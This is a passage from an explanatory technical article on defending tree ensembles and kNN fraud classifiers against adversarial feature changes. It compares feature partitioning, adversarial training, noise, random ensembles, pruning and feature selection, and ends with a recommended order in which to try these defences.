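| Partitioned for b = 2 | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Partitioned for b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |

Changing one feature lowered the ordinary forest's accuracy by 38 points. Partitioning for five changes limited the loss to three points, but accuracy on clean data was already ten points lower. Simply choosing each tree's features at random did nearly as well against one change. The paper reports only accuracy, so the effect on missed spam and false alarms is unknown.

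The method comes with a quick certificate. For each correctly classified record, the tester counts the trees that are wrong and, for each feature, the correct trees that test it on the record's path. Suppose 10 of 100 trees are wrong and the two most used features appear on the paths of 18 and 15 correct trees. Changing any two features can leave at most 43 trees wrong, so the vote cannot change. On breast cancer data with b = 3, this certified 87.6% accuracy against two changes, while the true figure, found by exhaustive search, was 90.0%. With b = 1 it certified nothing, although the true figure was 67%.

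For payments, each group should contain all the features that a single action can change. The one-hot columns for device type belong in one group, and an amount belongs in the same group as any ratio computed from it. Otherwise, one action by the fraudster could affect several groups and break the guarantee. The method also needs many informative features. The two-feature example has too few, since even b = 1 requires three groups.

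### Training on attacked records and adding randomness

The most direct defence is to attack the model, add the altered frauds to the training data under their true label, and train again. This often helps neural networks, but the evidence that it helps trees is poor. Kantchelian and colleagues added altered records at each round of boosting. According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting model was harder to fool by changing only a few features, but could be fooled with a smaller total change or a smaller maximum change to any one feature.

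Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the order of training. Boosting never revises its early trees, so they remain weak however many attacked records are used to train the later ones. A forest trained from scratch would avoid this, but producing the records is slow because the exact solver can take up to an hour for each one. Training on records from a faster attack may teach the model to resist only that attack.

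Training on random noise takes less computation but is less reliable. In the July 2025 comparison, training on noisy copies of the radar signals raised the forests' accuracy under attack from 83% to 88%. On the German loan data, noise raised clean accuracy from 73% to 78% but cut accuracy under attack from 70% to 50%, a drop that a team testing only on clean data would have missed.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, combine noise, feature selection and randomness. They train ten classifiers on different feature sets and use a random third of them for each prediction. The attack's success rate fell from 100% against a single support vector machine to 32.5% against the ensemble, and accuracy on unperturbed data rose from 94.2% to 96.5%.

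Most of this improvement did not come from randomness, since the attack's success rate was still only 35.6% without it, compared with 51.5% without feature selection. The attack had no stated limit on the size of a change, so a low success rate may mean only that the search stopped early. The test used 600 artificial records with balanced classes and did not include trees or kNN.

Randomness has a particular weakness in payments because a fraudster can try again. If a disguised payment has a 30% chance of passing each time, a fraudster who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

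### Removing stored records from kNN

kNN has no splits to choose, so its defences change the stored records, the number of neighbours or the features. Yang and colleagues proposed adversarial pruning, which removes the fewest training records such that any two that remain from opposite classes are at least 2r apart. With k = 1, every remaining record is then at least r from the nearest boundary. With two classes, a computer can find the smallest set of removals quickly.

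Pruning as few training points as possible is risky when one class is rare. For the two-feature example with k = 1, the table shows the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the predicted class of x after pruning.

| Required gap, 2r | Records removed | Smallest change that disguises x | Legitimate training records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.144 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.34 | Legitimate (0.50, 0.60) | 0.230 | 0 of 6 |
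| 0.34 | Fraud (0.80, 0.70) | 0.125 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.42 | Both frauds | x is never flagged | 0 of 6 |
| 0.42, frauds protected | The three legitimate records nearest the frauds | 0.335 | 1 of 6 |

For a gap of 0.34, removing one record is enough. The rule allows removing either the legitimate record, which makes x much harder to disguise, or the fraud, which makes it easier. For a gap of 0.42, the smallest solution is to remove both frauds, and the classifier then flags nothing.

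The same could happen at a bank with 170 frauds among 100,000 payments. Deleting all the frauds always satisfies the condition and removes only 0.17% of the data. A fraud team should let pruning remove only legitimate records. In the example, pruning this way more than doubles the change needed but adds one false alarm. Lowering the flagging threshold at k = 5 had much the same effect.

Before pruning, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's robust version of 1-NN marks records whose labels agree with a clear majority of a larger neighbourhood, and it always keeps them. This protects typical records of a common class. Isolated frauds surrounded by legitimate payments would rarely be marked, so this step may do little to protect the class that matters most.

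Increasing k instead is limited, as described earlier, because the theory requires values so large that frauds, being rare, could never be a majority of the neighbours. It is more practical to increase k moderately and lower the threshold for flagging fraud.

### Rescaling and removing features

Rescaling can reduce the influence of attacker-controlled fields on a kNN classifier. If the bank halves the scale of feature 2 in the example, an attacker who controls only that feature has to lower it by 0.383 in its original units to fool 1-NN, up from 0.283. If the bank reduces the scale to a fifth, no change to feature 2 works. But halving the scale of feature 2 also makes it easier to attack through feature 1, where the change needed falls from 0.225 to 0.169, so rescaling helps only if the bank knows which fields are easy to alter.

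Dropping a feature is the extreme case, and it also works for trees. But most feature-reduction software selects features by how well they predict the class, regardless of who controls them. Meymani and Razavi-Far compared four such methods in their malware test, with more than 260 features and uniform shifts of at most 0.25 or 0.5 standard deviations. The table shows whether each method reduced the accuracy lost to the attack.

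| Method | Single tree | Forest | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep features with the most information about the class | Helped at both sizes | Helped only at 0.5 | Helped at both sizes |
| Keep features whose shuffling hurts accuracy most | Helped at both sizes | Helped only at 0.5 | Helped only at 0.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Helped at both sizes | Made it worse | Made it much worse |
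| Repeatedly drop the least important feature | Made it worse | Mostly made it worse | Made it worse at 0.25 |

When the experimenters gave each of the 16 malware classes equal weight, PCA no longer helped the tree, and only the first method still helped kNN. PCA may have hurt kNN because of how the attack works, though nobody has tested this explanation. Adding 0.25 to each of 260 features moves a record by about 4 in ℓ2. If PCA keeps most of that movement but discards other differences between records, the same shift can carry a record past more of its neighbours.

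The measure also leaves out any loss on clean data. If reducing the features lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 70% and accuracy under attack stays at 60%, the measured damage falls from 30 points to 10, although the classifier is no more accurate under attack.

### An order in which to try the defences

Cheap changes that remove an attacker's easiest options should come before new training algorithms:

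1. Drop the features that an attacker can alter cheaply, or replace them with ones that the bank can verify. Retraining without them, as Kireev and colleagues did, shows how much accuracy this costs.
2. Tune the existing model for recall under attack. For a forest, try shallower trees. For kNN, try different scales, a moderate k and a lower threshold for flagging.
3. Train a forest with robust splitting, letting only frauds move and setting limits for each feature and direction. Start with narrow limits, and widen them only while recall under attack improves.
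4. If a fraudster can replace a few fields completely and many other features are informative, try feature partitioning, with related columns in the same group.
5. For kNN, prune legitimate records that lie close to frauds and leave every fraud in place.
6. Leave retraining on attacked records, added noise and random ensembles until last, since the evidence for them on tabular data is weakest.

After each step, the tester should match the false-positive rate again and run new attacks against the new model. Altered fraud cases saved from an earlier test were built to fool the old model, so they would make almost any replacement look more robust than it is.
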